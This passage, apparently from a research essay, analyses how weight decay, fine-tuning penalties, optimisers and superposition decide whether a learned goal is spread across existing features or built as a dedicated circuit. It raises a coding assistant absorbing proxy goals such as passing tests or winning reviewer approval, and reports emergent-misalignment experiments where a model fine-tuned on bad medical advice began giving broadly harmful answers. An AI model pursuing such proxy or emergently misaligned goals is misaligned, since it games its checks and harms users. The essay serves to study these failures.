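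A goal that sends one signal to m places has a single singular value, √(mq). The weight penalty is the square of that value for a single matrix and twice the value for a product of two matrices, which gives mq and 2√(mq) again. Ridge penalties on the two factors act like a lasso penalty on the strengths of the signals, an equivalence Hastie calls "Ridge + ridge = lasso". *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) gives the same nuclear-norm penalty for two-layer linear networks and a different one for deeper networks.

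The difference also affects whether a weak signal survives training. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that in a two-layer linear network with uncorrelated, equally scaled inputs, weight decay of strength λ shrinks a signal of strength s to s − λ, or to zero if s is below λ. In a single matrix, the signal shrinks to s/(1 + λ), which is never zero. With λ = 0.4, a signal of strength 1 falls to 0.6 in the two-layer network and 0.71 in the single matrix, while a signal of strength 0.2 falls to zero and 0.14. So a goal that improves performance only slightly could persist as a set of direct readings where weight decay would have removed a dedicated circuit.

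Nuclear-norm pressure can act on a network long before it reaches its final weights. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the gap between the two penalties shrinks exponentially during training if the training steps are very small and the weights stay bounded. They confirmed this by training pairs of 5-by-5 matrices, and the gap shrank faster when weight decay was stronger.

The attention layers of a transformer, which move information between positions in a text, contain such products. One pair of matrices determines which positions a layer attends to, and another determines what information it passes on. In experiments with language and vision models, weight decay substantially reduced the rank of these products, meaning the number of separate signals they carry, even when the models never saw the same training data twice. It also made performance worse in some tasks, which suggests that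 it had removed signals the models could have used. An attention layer needs weight in both matrices of a pair to carry a new signal, so a weak goal gets the full benefit of reading features directly with little weight norm only in parts of the network that read them through a single matrix.

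## What changes when the goal is learned after the world model?

Developers usually build an assistant in two stages. They first pretrain a network to predict huge amounts of text, which gives it most of its world model. Then they fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. The network therefore already has useful weights when it starts to learn the goal. If fine-tuning ends near those weights, the relevant cost of a goal may be how far the weights have to move rather than how large they become.

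### Distance from zero and distance from the pretrained weights

Let θ be the model's weights and θ₀ their pretrained values. Ordinary weight decay penalises ‖θ‖², the squared norm, while the alternative penalises ‖θ − θ₀‖², the squared distance from the pretrained weights. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) recommended the squared distance as the standard penalty for fine-tuning. Li and colleagues argued that ordinary decay pulls weights towards zero, and so away from values that hold useful knowledge. In their tests on image classifiers, penalties centred on the pretrained weights worked better than ordinary decay.

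For a goal, the two penalties agree on some changes and disagree sharply on others:

| Change to the network | Change in squared norm | Squared distance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Add a reader with gain 1 to a feature with G = 10 | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| Build a new unit with gain 1 | +2 | 2 |
| Raise the gain of a feature's only reader from 10 to 11 | +2 | 0.05 |
| Delete a unit with G = 10 | −20 | 20 |

The first two rows match because the weights that change start at zero. In the third row, the feature's incoming length and its reader's weight each rise from 3.16 to 3.32. This move is small, but it adds a lot to the weight-decay penalty because both weights are already large. So if pretraining has already given a network some tendency to write code that passes tests, strengthening that tendency could require moving the weights only a very short distance.

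In the last row, a limit on diffuse goals no longer applies. A network with the smallest possible norm would merge ten duplicate features into one, which would end the advantage of reading all ten. Under the distance penalty, deleting nine of them would add 180 to the penalty, so the duplicates remain, along with that advantage.

Many fine-tuning runs don't penalise distance from the starting weights θ₀, so distance may not predict which solution they reach. It does in a linear model with squared error, where gradient descent from θ₀ ends at the perfect fit closest to θ₀. Lippl and Lindsey also use distance to analyse ReLU networks, but only as a heuristic.

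An explicit penalty on distance from the starting weights makes the approximation safer. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) prove a fixed bound on how far the weights can drift with the penalty, whereas the corresponding bound without it grows with training time. Staying close favours the lazy regime, in which the network's features hardly change and training mostly adjusts how strongly the network uses them. In the rich regime, the features themselves change. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning is not always lazy. Forcing it to be lazy with a strong distance penalty on every weight tends to give a poor fit to the new data (*Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, 2024).

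### What a pretrained feature does to the cost of a new use

Lippl and Lindsey's simplest model is a diagonal linear network. It multiplies each input by a feature weight, which sets the size of a feature, and then by a readout weight. The product of the two weights is that input's coefficient in the output. They pretrain the network from tiny weights on one task, reset the readout weights to a small constant, and train it on a second task until the error is zero.

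Let β_aux be a feature's coefficient after pretraining and β its coefficient after fine-tuning. Pretraining from tiny weights leaves the two weights balanced, so each has size √|β_aux|. If the feature then stays fixed, the cost of a new coefficient is the familiar g²/G, with the pretrained coefficient in place of existing use:

β² / |β_aux|

If β_aux is small, training also enlarges the feature, and the formula changes. Lippl and Lindsey prove that, among all the solutions that fit the second task perfectly, training finds the one with the smallest total penalty. When the reading weights restart near zero, each feature contributes

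P = |β_aux| · q(2β / |β_aux|), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2)

No one adds this penalty to the training objective. It results from gradient descent in very small steps. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

| Pretrained coefficient | Penalty for β = 1 | Penalty for β = 2 | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 3.30 | 3.5 |
| 0.001 | 13.2 | 29.2 | 2.2 |

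Doubling the new coefficient on a large pretrained feature quadruples the penalty, which favours spreading the goal across several features. If pretraining left the feature almost at zero, doubling the coefficient only slightly more than doubles the penalty, so the goal tends to use a few such features.

In that second case the penalty is roughly c|β|, where c grows with the logarithm of 1/|β_aux|. Training on both tasks at once, which leads to the group lasso, would give a penalty of about 2 in the bottom row instead of 13.2. In this model, learning the goal second strengthens the preference for existing features.

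Lippl and Lindsey tested these predictions by training networks on data generated by a known "teacher" function. When both tasks used the same features, fine-tuned diagonal networks needed fewer examples than networks trained from scratch, and did about as well as networks in which only the reading weights could change. When the tasks shared no features, fine-tuned networks learned faster if the second task depended on fewer features.

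### Turning a feature towards a new meaning

A ReLU unit has many incoming weights, so fine-tuning can also change the direction of its feature. For ReLU networks, Lippl and Lindsey calculate the smallest squared distance the weights must move to give each unit its new direction and strength. This distance depends on the feature's old size, its new strength, and the cosine similarity between its old and new directions.

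Suppose a goal needs a feature with a gain of 1, and the closest pretrained feature has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with it. If the pretrained feature's incoming weights have a squared length of 1 and its reading weight restarts at zero, turning and using it has a weight-norm cost of 0.94, compared with 2 for a new unit. If the squared length is 10, the cost rises to 2.02, slightly more than for a new unit, because a larger feature needs a smaller reading weight but turning it requires a larger change to its incoming weights.

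The teacher experiments showed the same pattern. When the second task's features had a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the first task's and were equally strong, fine-tuned networks did better than both jointly trained networks and networks trained from scratch. When the second task used weaker features, pretraining helped only if the directions were identical.

A network could thus change its feature for text about medicine into one for sound medical advice, whereas joint training would have built a separate unit. However, Lippl and Lindsey replaced the weights that had used the original features before fine-tuning, so changing a feature could not harm an earlier use. In an assistant, many parts of the network would still use the medical feature, and changing it would disrupt them all. If the fine-tuning examples never tested those other uses, the disruption would not increase the training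 error.

### Why the two exponents add up to 1

The two exponents that describe the cost of a new reading under joint training also describe the fine-tuning penalties. The order is the exponent of β, and a lower order means a stronger preference for few features. The feature dependence is the exponent of β_aux, which is −1 when doubling the pretrained coefficient halves the penalty and 0 when that coefficient makes no difference. As with joint training, the two add up to 1, which Lippl and Lindsey call a conservation law:

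order + feature dependence = 1

The reason is again the way the penalty scales. For fine-tuning, take the squared distance, with reading weights that restart at zero, and multiply every weight by √t, both before and after. Each coefficient is a product of two weights, so β and β_aux are both t times as large. The squared distance is also t times as large. Therefore

P(tβ, tβ_aux) = t · P(β, β_aux)

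Differentiating both sides with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives

β · ∂P/∂β + β_aux · ∂P/∂β_aux = P

Dividing by P turns the two terms on the left into the order and the feature dependence. The penalty for diagonal networks scales the same way, because the ratio β/β_aux doesn't change while the factor in front grows by a factor of t.

Under the law's trade-off, a penalty cannot have both an order of 1, which gives the strongest preference for few features, and a feature dependence of −1, which gives the strongest preference for pretrained features.

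The relation is exact only in a limiting case. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Lippl co-authored, proves that in diagonal networks the sum of the order and the dependence on pretraining can lie anywhere between 1 and 2. The scaling argument explains why. If the weights start pretraining at a noticeable size, or the reading weights restart at a noticeable size, the penalty contains a quantity that does not grow with the coefficients. When that quantity is very large, the penalty is close to plain β², with an order of 2 and no dependence on pretraining. Training then spreads the new task over all features alike, and the network gains nothing from having learned some of them before.

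### Nested feature selection

Between the extremes, the penalty favours both using pretrained features and using few of them. Lippl and Lindsey call this nested feature selection, because fine-tuning selects a small subset of the features that pretraining selected. It occurs when pretrained coefficients are moderately smaller than the new task requires. For example, with β_aux = 0.1 and β = 1, the formula for diagonal networks gives an order of 1.43 and a feature dependence of −0.43. For joint training, the figures are 1.10 and −0.10, so the old features have much less influence.

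To test for this regime, Lippl and Lindsey used a pretraining task with 40 active features and a second task that needed only some of them. A network that selects among its pretrained features should need fewer examples when the second task uses fewer of them. Diagonal networks at their normal scale hardly benefited from the second task using fewer features. After the researchers multiplied all the pretrained weights by a factor below 1, the networks did benefit, and they were still biased toward the old features over new ones.

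ReLU networks selected a subset without any rescaling, while jointly trained ones did not. The distance penalty could explain this, because its order falls when a feature has to turn slightly. But Lippl and Lindsey acknowledge that they saw this result before deriving the penalty, so it supports the explanation less than a successful prediction would.

Their 2024 experiments extended the test to image classifiers. They pretrained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on 98 of the 100 categories in the CIFAR-100 collection of small photographs, then fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart. Shrinking the weights between the two stages improved accuracy. With small enough weights, the network's internal activity also varied along fewer dimensions after fine-tuning than before, and nearly all the remaining dimensions came from pretraining, as expected under nested selection.

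A Vision Transformer, a transformer for images, showed the same pattern without rescaling. Shrinking or enlarging its weights made it less accurate. The scale at which selection occurs therefore differs between architectures, and the theory of shallow networks does not predict that scale.

### Four regimes and the form of a goal

Anguita and colleagues map the whole range for diagonal networks and distinguish four regimes. The last column applies their results to goals:

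| Regime | Penalty | Form a goal would tend to take |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | β²/\|β_aux\| | Spread over many strong pretrained features |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Intermediate | A few features selected from the pretrained ones |
| Rich, independent of pretraining | \|β\| | A few features, newly built if those fit best |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | β² | Spread over old and new features alike |

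The difference matters when several features could explain the same training rewards. Suppose the coding assistant's network has separate features for whether a program passes its tests, whether a reviewer will approve it, and whether it does what the user asked, and that these almost always agree during fine-tuning. In the first regime, the assistant would tend to acquire a blend of all three, weighted by their pretrained strength, which would include the feature the developers intended but also the two proxies. In the second, it might rely on only one or two features, which could leave out the intended one.

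Three settings determine the regime: the overall size of the weights at the start of pretraining, the relative size of the two layers, and the size at which the reading weights restart. Relative size matters even for two networks with the same pretrained coefficient. For example, one network can reach a coefficient of 1 with a feature and a reading weight that are both of size 1, and another with a feature of size 0.1 and a reading weight of 10. They behave identically until the reading weight restarts near zero. The squared distance to a new coefficient of 1 is then 0.67 for the larger feature and 1.81 for the smaller one, which is close to the 2 needed for a feature that does not exist yet. So two models with the same behaviour after pretraining could go on to represent the same goal differently.

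Anguita and colleagues tested these settings on ResNets, again with 98 pretraining categories and two for fine-tuning, over fifty random splits. Smaller early layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, while a larger overall scale reduced it. Smaller reading weights helped with a moderate number of examples. Smaller early layers still helped with a different optimiser, with a 60/40 split of the categories, and when the second task was to classify photographs of house numbers.

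The researchers also pretrained transformers with a single hidden layer on modular arithmetic, which means finding the remainder after division by a fixed number. They then fine-tuned the networks on nine divisors, some of them new. Networks that had started with smaller embedding weights, the first weights applied to an input, generally made fewer errors. Divisors whose prime factors were all new were harder to learn, as expected if the networks were reusing features. These tests support the direction of the effect more than the map, since the researchers did not control how many features each task needed or shared.

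The size of the training steps can also change the regime. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) started diagonal networks from pretrained features and fine-tuned them on a task that needed only some of those features. The networks largely kept the features the new task did not need when the steps were small, but lost many of them when the steps were large. Rofin and colleagues found a similar effect in language models with about a billion weights.

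### Adding a new feature without disturbing the old ones

Some goals may depend on a quantity that the world model does not contain. Fine-tuning then has to build a new feature, and it might damage existing ones. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, September 2026) proves that fine-tuning can avoid this damage under certain conditions.

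The network starts with m correct features and one spare unit, which has very small incoming weights in a random direction. The task requires all m features and one new one. The outgoing weights learn much faster than the incoming weights, so at each moment they fit the data as well as the current features allow. Each unit's incoming weights then change direction at a rate inversely proportional to their squared length. A spare unit with incoming weights of length 0.001 can turn a million times as fast as a feature with weights of length 1, so it finds the missing direction before the others have noticeably moved.

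The number of examples needed to learn a new feature is proportional to the number of inputs and doesn't depend on how many features the network already has. Learning all the features from scratch would take a number of examples that also grows with the number of features, m. The proof assumes that the inputs are normally distributed, the features are at right angles to each other, the old features were learned perfectly, there are many more inputs than features, and only one feature is new.

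In experiments with 20 old features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples, the method learned the new feature and left the old ones almost unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning, which used one learning rate for both layers, fitted the training data but made worse predictions on new data. Boursier and Flammarion report that it turned the old features only slightly, to a cosine similarity of about 0.997 with their original directions, but that this was enough to do harm. The method also did better than ordinary fine-tuning when they started from networks they had actually pretrained, although these needed more examples.

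Training with a distance penalty also preserved the old features and learned the new one, but it worked well only when the penalty applied to just the incoming weights. A spare unit can then point in any direction with almost no penalty, because its outgoing weight can grow without being penalized. If the incoming weights have length 0.001, a gain of 1 requires an outgoing weight of 1,000. The penalty on the incoming weights is then at most about 0.000004, while a penalty on all the weights would be about a million.

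The two-timescale method produces the same kind of lopsided unit because it keeps the length of each unit's incoming weights constant. A balanced unit that computes the same function would have a squared norm of 2. Fine-tuning can therefore build a dedicated goal circuit that is very high on both measures, because small units learn fastest. Only weight decay or further training of both layers would lower them.

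## Does the reasoning survive in deep transformers and with modern optimisers?

The argument for diffuse goals holds up fairly well, because reading an existing feature takes one new layer of weights however deep the model is. The exact weight-norm estimates hold up less well, because real models rescale their activations, use optimisers that change what weight decay does, and store more features than they have dimensions.

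### Longer chains of new weights

Suppose a new circuit passes a signal through L weights in sequence, and their product is the gain g. The average of several positive numbers is never less than their geometric mean, and applying this to the squared weights gives

w₁² + w₂² + … + w_L² ≥ L·g^(2/L)

The two sides are equal when all the weights have the same size. The formula gives a weight-norm cost of 2g for a new unit (L = 2) and g² for reading a feature of size 1 (L = 1).

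*Implicit bias of SGD in L₂-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) states the same result for whole matrices. The smallest squared weight norm of an L-layer linear network that computes a given matrix is L times the sum of s^(2/L) over the matrix's singular values s. Ongie and Parhi prove that the lower bound also holds for deep ReLU networks, if g is the largest factor by which the network magnifies a change in its input.

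Splitting the signal equally among k parallel chains changes the minimum to

k × L·(g/k)^(2/L) = k^(1 − 2/L) × L·g^(2/L)

The exponent 1 − 2/L is negative for a single weight, zero for two and positive for longer chains:

| New weights in sequence (L) | One chain, gain 1 | Ten chains, gain 0.1 each | One chain, gain 0.01 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.5 | 0.14 |
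| 4 | 4 | 12.6 | 0.40 |

Weight decay favours having few new deep circuits. It also penalises weak ones heavily relative to their effect. With four weights in sequence, reducing the gain by a factor of 100 reduces the penalty only by a factor of 10.

In a deep network, a mixture of two goals can also require a larger weight norm than either goal alone. Suppose a model pursues two unrelated goals at half strength, each through its own chain of four weights. The squared weights in the two chains sum to 5.7, compared with 4 for either goal alone at full strength. If the model instead reads each goal directly from a feature of size 1, the sum is 0.5 for the mixture and 1 for either goal alone. Ongie and Parhi prove more generally that, in networks with more than two layers and at least two inputs and outputs, the average of two functions can require a larger weight norm than either function.

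Training may not find the arrangement with the fewest chains. *Implicit bias of SGD in L₂-regularized linear DNNs* points out that when L is greater than 2, the training objective can have several local minima with different numbers of signals. Gradient descent from a random starting point almost surely ends in one of them, but not necessarily the best one. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (2022) shows that when a very deep ReLU network fits its data with the smallest norm, a single direction dominates its weight matrices on average. But that result assumes training has reached the smallest norm.

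### How skip connections shorten the chain

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so a signal in a 50-layer model can skip the layers that are irrelevant to it instead of passing through 50 matrices.

Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, worked out the smallest weight norm for linear networks with an input matrix, an output matrix and a series of skippable blocks, each made of two matrices. If the penalty is the same for all weights, a signal with a gain g of at most 1 adds 2g to the minimum penalty, however many blocks there are. Without skip connections, a signal with a gain of 1 would add 22 in a network with ten blocks, because it would pass through all 22 matrices.

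Splitting a weak signal therefore doesn't change the norm, just as in a two-layer network. For gains above 1, amplifying the signal a little in each block lowers the norm, so the preference for few signals returns. With ten blocks, a single signal with a gain of 10 adds about 7.1 to the norm, while ten signals with a gain of 1 add 20 in total.

For a goal, L is the number of new weights that the signal must pass through in sequence, which can be far smaller than the depth of the model. If the goal reads an existing feature directly, L = 1, so spreading the reading over redundant features still saves norm. A new unit that reads from the residual stream and writes back to it has L = 2. If the goal needs one new unit to process the output of another, L = 4. A coding assistant that aimed at a quantity its world model already computes would avoid long chains, while one that had to compute a new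 quantity in several steps would face strong pressure to compute it only once.

### When shrinking a weight changes nothing

Most language models also normalise their activations. A common method, RMSNorm, divides a list of activations by the square root of their mean square, then multiplies each one by a learned scale factor. For example, the activations 3 and 4 become about 0.85 and 1.13 before the scale factors are applied, and so do 6 and 8. Doubling all the weights that produced these activations therefore has no effect on anything afterwards.

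This breaks the link between the size of a weight and its influence, though not in the same way everywhere:

- A matrix that reads normalised activations can shrink while the scale factors grow to compensate. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, use this fact to show that fixing such a matrix's norm need not limit what the network can compute.
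- If the model normalises a matrix's output immediately, as some models do with the queries and keys in their attention layers, the matrix's overall size has no effect at all.
- A matrix that writes to the residual stream shares it with other matrices. Shrinking that matrix alone reduces its share of the stream, but shrinking everything that writes to the stream by the same factor changes nothing.
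- The output layer's size usually does matter, because it affects how confident the model's predictions are. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) describes an optimiser called AdamC that treats every linear layer except this one as normalised.

Wen and colleagues add that many matrices in language models are only approximately scale invariant, so rescaling them changes the error a little. The norms of embeddings and of the scale factors can still carry information.

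Suppose a goal's readings add 0.1 to a matrix's squared norm, which is 100. If the whole matrix shrinks to a tenth of its size and the scale factors grow tenfold, the readings add only 0.001, but the goal is exactly as strong as before. The goal's share of the squared norm is still about 0.1%. Comparisons between two sets of readings in the same matrix therefore remain valid under normalisation, but comparing a circuit in one layer with readings in another is unreliable unless both layers' scales are known.

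Weight decay has a different job in a scale-invariant matrix. Each update tends to make the matrix larger, and decay makes it smaller, until the two effects cancel. In the simplest model, the updates are random, have a fixed length U and are at right angles to the current weights. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, the squared norm grows by η²U² per step and decay removes about 2ηλ times the squared norm. They balance when

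‖W‖² = ηU² / (2λ)

This formula does not depend on what the matrix has learned. According to Wen and colleagues, weight decay here mainly controls how fast the matrix turns, because an update of a given length turns a small matrix further than a large one.

A test of this idea removed weight decay from the attention and feedforward matrices and held each matrix's norm constant. On models with 1.2 billion parameters, the standard baseline needed 20–30% more training data to match this method combined with the optimiser Muon, but only about 10% more to match Muon with ordinary weight decay. So a language model can perform well without any pressure towards smaller norms in those matrices.

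Spreading a goal across redundant features may still help it in such a model, because training then has to turn the weight matrix less. In a matrix with a norm of 10, reading one feature with G = 10 at a gain of 1 takes a weight of 0.32, which turns the matrix by about 1.8 degrees. Reading ten redundant features takes ten weights of 0.032 and turns it by about 0.6 degrees. This is a preference for nearby solutions, like the one in fine-tuning, and does not depend on a smaller total norm.

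### What weight decay does under AdamW

Few developers train language models with plain gradient descent. For years the standard optimiser was AdamW, and Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, describes a shift towards Muon since 2025. Both use decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights separately from the update u:

new w = (1 − ηλ)w − ηu

If training settles, the shrinkage λw and the update u must cancel for each weight w, so w = −u/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. In plain gradient descent, u is the slope of the error, which gives the usual penalty on the squared norm. AdamW divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent slopes. The result usually lies between −1 and 1 however steep the slope is, so a weight that has stopped changing usually lies between −1/λ and 1/λ.

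Xie and Li (2024) prove in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if AdamW converges when training on all the data at every step, it reaches a point that satisfies the standard conditions for minimising the error while keeping every weight within 1/λ of zero. The proof requires the setting that controls how quickly the optimiser forgets past gradients to be no greater than the corresponding setting for squared gradients. In experiments with a small two-layer transformer, the largest weight stayed near or below the predicted limits of 1 and 0.5 in three configurations, but exceeded them with AdamW's default settings.

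A limit on the largest weight favours spreading a goal across features more strongly than a limit on the squared norm does. If 100 readings with weights of 0.01 replace one reading with a weight of 1, the ordinary norm falls by a factor of 10 and the largest weight by a factor of 100. The best split also changes when the features differ. For two redundant features with existing uses of 9 and 1, gains of 0.9 and 0.1 gave the smallest squared norm. The features have sizes of 3 and 1, so those gains need reading weights of 0.3 and 0.1. Minimising the largest weight instead sets both weights to 0.25. The gains are then 0.75 and 0.25, so the less-used feature supplies a quarter of the goal instead of a tenth.

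Under the squared norm, the choice between direct readings and a dedicated circuit depends on how many places the goal must influence. If the limit is on the largest weight instead, that number no longer matters, because a thousand weights of 0.3 have the same maximum as one. Replacing them with a circuit of two weights in sequence would require weights of about 0.55, since 0.55² is about 0.3. A limit on the largest weight therefore favours direct readings when they need weights below 1, and a circuit when direct readings would need weights above 1.

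But a limit has no effect on weights that are nowhere near it. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10, and both a diffuse goal and a dedicated circuit could easily stay inside it. Xie and Li also expect that training with very noisy slopes will not reach the limit. In that case AdamW divides mostly by the noise, and the balance becomes

slope + λσw = 0

where σ is the amount of noise in that weight's slope. This is the balance for a penalty on squared weights again, except that each weight has its own price. A weight with twice as much noise costs twice as much. Language models train on small random samples of text, so this weighted version of the squared norm is probably a better guide to them than the strict limit.

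### What weight decay does under Muon

For each weight matrix, Muon takes the matrix of recent slopes and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1, so the update moves equally far in every direction that the slopes contain. By the same reasoning, the largest singular value of the weights is then at most 1/λ. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, prove that, under certain conditions, Muon converges to a point that satisfies the standard conditions for minimising the error within this limit. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) describes the same constraint.

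Consider a matrix that carries one signal with a strength of 5, and compare three ways to add a reading with a gain of 1:

| Change to the matrix | Squared norm | Largest singular value |
|---|---:|---:|
| No change | 25 | 5 |
| Strengthen the existing signal | 36 | 6 |
| Send the existing signal to a new place | 26 | 5.10 |
| Send a signal from an unused direction to an unused output | 26 | 5 |

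The last change leaves the largest singular value unchanged, and would do so for any gain up to 5. Small readings in unused directions therefore don't bring the matrix closer to Muon's limit, but another reading of the strongest signal does. This removes the advantage of reading heavily used features, because the most heavily used directions reach the limit first.

It is unclear how often matrices reach the limit on their singular values. Apte notes that the largest singular values in a transformer's feedforward blocks can exceed 1/λ. But practical versions of Muon often multiply the update by 0.2√n, where n is the matrix's larger dimension, and this raises the limit by the same factor. For n = 4,096, the factor is 12.8.

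*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) gives more direct evidence that Muon leads networks to share less, though the evidence concerns the path of training more than weight decay. The paper describes a linear network trained with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output. Every combination required the same underlying mapping, but training included only two output types for each input type. Gradient descent found the shared mapping, so the network also gave correct answers for combinations left out of training. A simplified form of Muon fitted the training combinations perfectly but failed on the others, and the network's middle layer carried many more separate signals than the four the task needed.

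The full version of Muon showed a similar weakness when two-layer transformers learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The transformer trained with gradient descent could also count in steps of −2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly at this. Dragutinović and colleagues' explanation is that gradient descent learns strong features first and can build on them, whereas Muon learns all the features at once.

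The choice of optimiser can also change which of two equally predictive features a network relies on. In another of their experiments, each handwritten digit came with a single bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. Networks trained with Muon relied more on the pixel than those trained with gradient descent, which relied more on the digit's shape. When the pixel was bright enough, gradient descent became worse than Muon. These networks are tiny, so the experiments show that such effects are possible but not how large they are in a language model.

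Even the limit may disappear from future training runs. Apte proposes weakening weight decay as the learning rate falls, so that it no longer pulls the weights away from the lowest error by the end of training. In a model with about 930 million parameters, this method reached the same error as ordinary decay in 30% fewer steps. If developers adopt it, any preference for small weights will act mainly early in training.

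### Interference between features

The reasoning so far has assumed that each feature has its own clean signal, but a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks do this when each feature is rarely active, and that they can compute with features stored this way. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found strong superposition in four families of open language models.

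Because feature directions overlap, a component that reads one feature also picks up a little of the others. With many more features than dimensions, the typical overlap between two feature directions is about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 4,096, it is 1/64, or about 0.016. That is harmless for one pair, but if 100 other features are active at strength 1, their contributions add up to random interference of about 0.16.

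If the other features point in random directions, the average squared interference is

‖w‖² × A/d

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared reading weights and A is the number of other active features. So interference acts like an extra penalty on the squared weights of the reading. It raises the error itself, and would therefore push towards small readings even if the optimiser used no weight decay at all.

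This favours averaging redundant features. Reading ten features of size 1 at a gain of 0.1 each, instead of one at full gain, cuts the interference from 0.16 to about 0.05, provided the ten directions are nearly at right angles. Heavily used features also help, because they are larger and so can be read with a smaller weight, which picks up less of everything else. If the goal instead needs ten different features at full gain, the interference rises to about 0.5, half as strong as any one of the signals.

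Alternatively, the network can clean up the feature with a new ReLU that subtracts 0.5 from the noisy signal, outputs zero if the result is negative, and doubles whatever is left. Interference of about 0.16 rarely gets past this threshold when the feature is absent. When the feature is present, the signal comes out at full strength, but the remaining noise doubles. The doubling also raises the balanced unit's norm cost from 2 to 4. With λ = 0.0001, the unit adds 0.0004 to the training objective, so it is worthwhile if the interference would have raised the error by more than that. A clean signal is especially useful when many parts of the network depend on it, which favours a dedicated goal circuit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, treats sparsity and nonlinear decoding of this kind as the two main influences on how harmful overlap is.

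Weight decay also affects the amount of superposition. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to compress 1,000 features into between 10 and 100 dimensions and then recover them. With strong decay, the model represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rarest. With negative decay, which pushed each feature's weights towards a length of 1, it represented nearly all of them with overlap. More decay could therefore make common features cleaner while removing rare ones that a goal might have used. A decay of 0.1 was enough for weak superposition in the small model, but this probably doesn't carry over to large language models, which developers often train with that value.

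### How each departure affects the two forms of goal

| Departure from the toy network | Diffuse goals | Dedicated goal circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Several new weights in sequence | No change for direct readings of existing features | Fewer circuits; weak ones become relatively expensive |
| Skip connections | Readers in any later layer can use a feature | Weak circuits can be split at no cost; strong ones still favour few signals |
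| Normalisation | Squared weights are comparable within a matrix but not between layers | A circuit's norm may say little about its influence |
| AdamW, if weights reach the limit | Stronger push to spread, including over less-used features | Favoured only where direct readings would need weights above 1 |
| AdamW with noisy slopes | Squared norm applies, with a separate price for each weight | Same |
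| Muon | Small readings in unused directions are free; heavy use brings no discount | New circuits in unused directions are also free; less pressure to share |
| Superposition | Averaging reduces interference; reading many different features increases it | A cleaned-up signal can justify the extra norm |

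## Does fine-tuning settle on the shared solution with the smaller norm?

A direct test of the norm account would compare two fine-tuned models that fit the same training data, one by reusing something the network already contains and the other by adding a restriction of its own. The closest experiments so far come from research on emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on bad examples from one field starts to misbehave in many others. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives insecure code as an example of such a field. It attributes the effect to personas, the different types of people a model learns to imitate from its training text, some of whom are careless or misleading.

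### Teaching a model to be bad at one thing

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a chat model on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Soligo describes the model as going from recommending the wrong vitamin to advising users to start a pyramid scheme.

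A model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally would also have fitted the training examples. Turner and colleagues call this the narrow solution, and they use "general solution" for the one that training found.

Diluting the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects did not produce a useful narrow model. When a sixth of the examples were bad, the model still became generally misaligned. At a dilution of 1 to 12, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

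The researchers therefore penalised changes to the model's behaviour in other fields. They used KL divergence to measure how far the fine-tuned model's predicted probabilities were from the original's on good and bad advice about subjects such as finance. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. Some models trained with a weaker penalty also looked narrow at first, but became generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the learned change. These models had learned the general solution in a suppressed form, so the researchers excluded them from the comparison.

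On the norm account, the narrow solution should have a larger weight norm. The general solution can use an existing feature for harmful advice directly, while the narrow one also needs a new unit to check that the text is medical.

### Training loss at each norm

Turner and colleagues trained narrow and general versions of three kinds of change to the model, all at layer 24 of 48. The simplest was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that the model adds to its residual stream regardless of the text. The other two were LoRA adapters. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W fixed and learns an addition to it, BA, which is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. In one adapter BA had rank 1, so it could carry only one signal, and in the other it had rank 32.

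The original weights stay fixed, so the size of the learned change is the model's distance from its pretrained weights. The experiment is therefore relevant to norm cost measured by that distance, which is the more relevant version for fine-tuning.

The researchers call a solution efficient if it reaches a low training loss (the error on the training data) with a small norm. To measure efficiency, they multiplied each learned change by a range of factors and recorded the loss each time. A factor of 0 gives the original chat model, 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and 2 doubles the change and its norm. The results form a curve of loss against norm for each solution.

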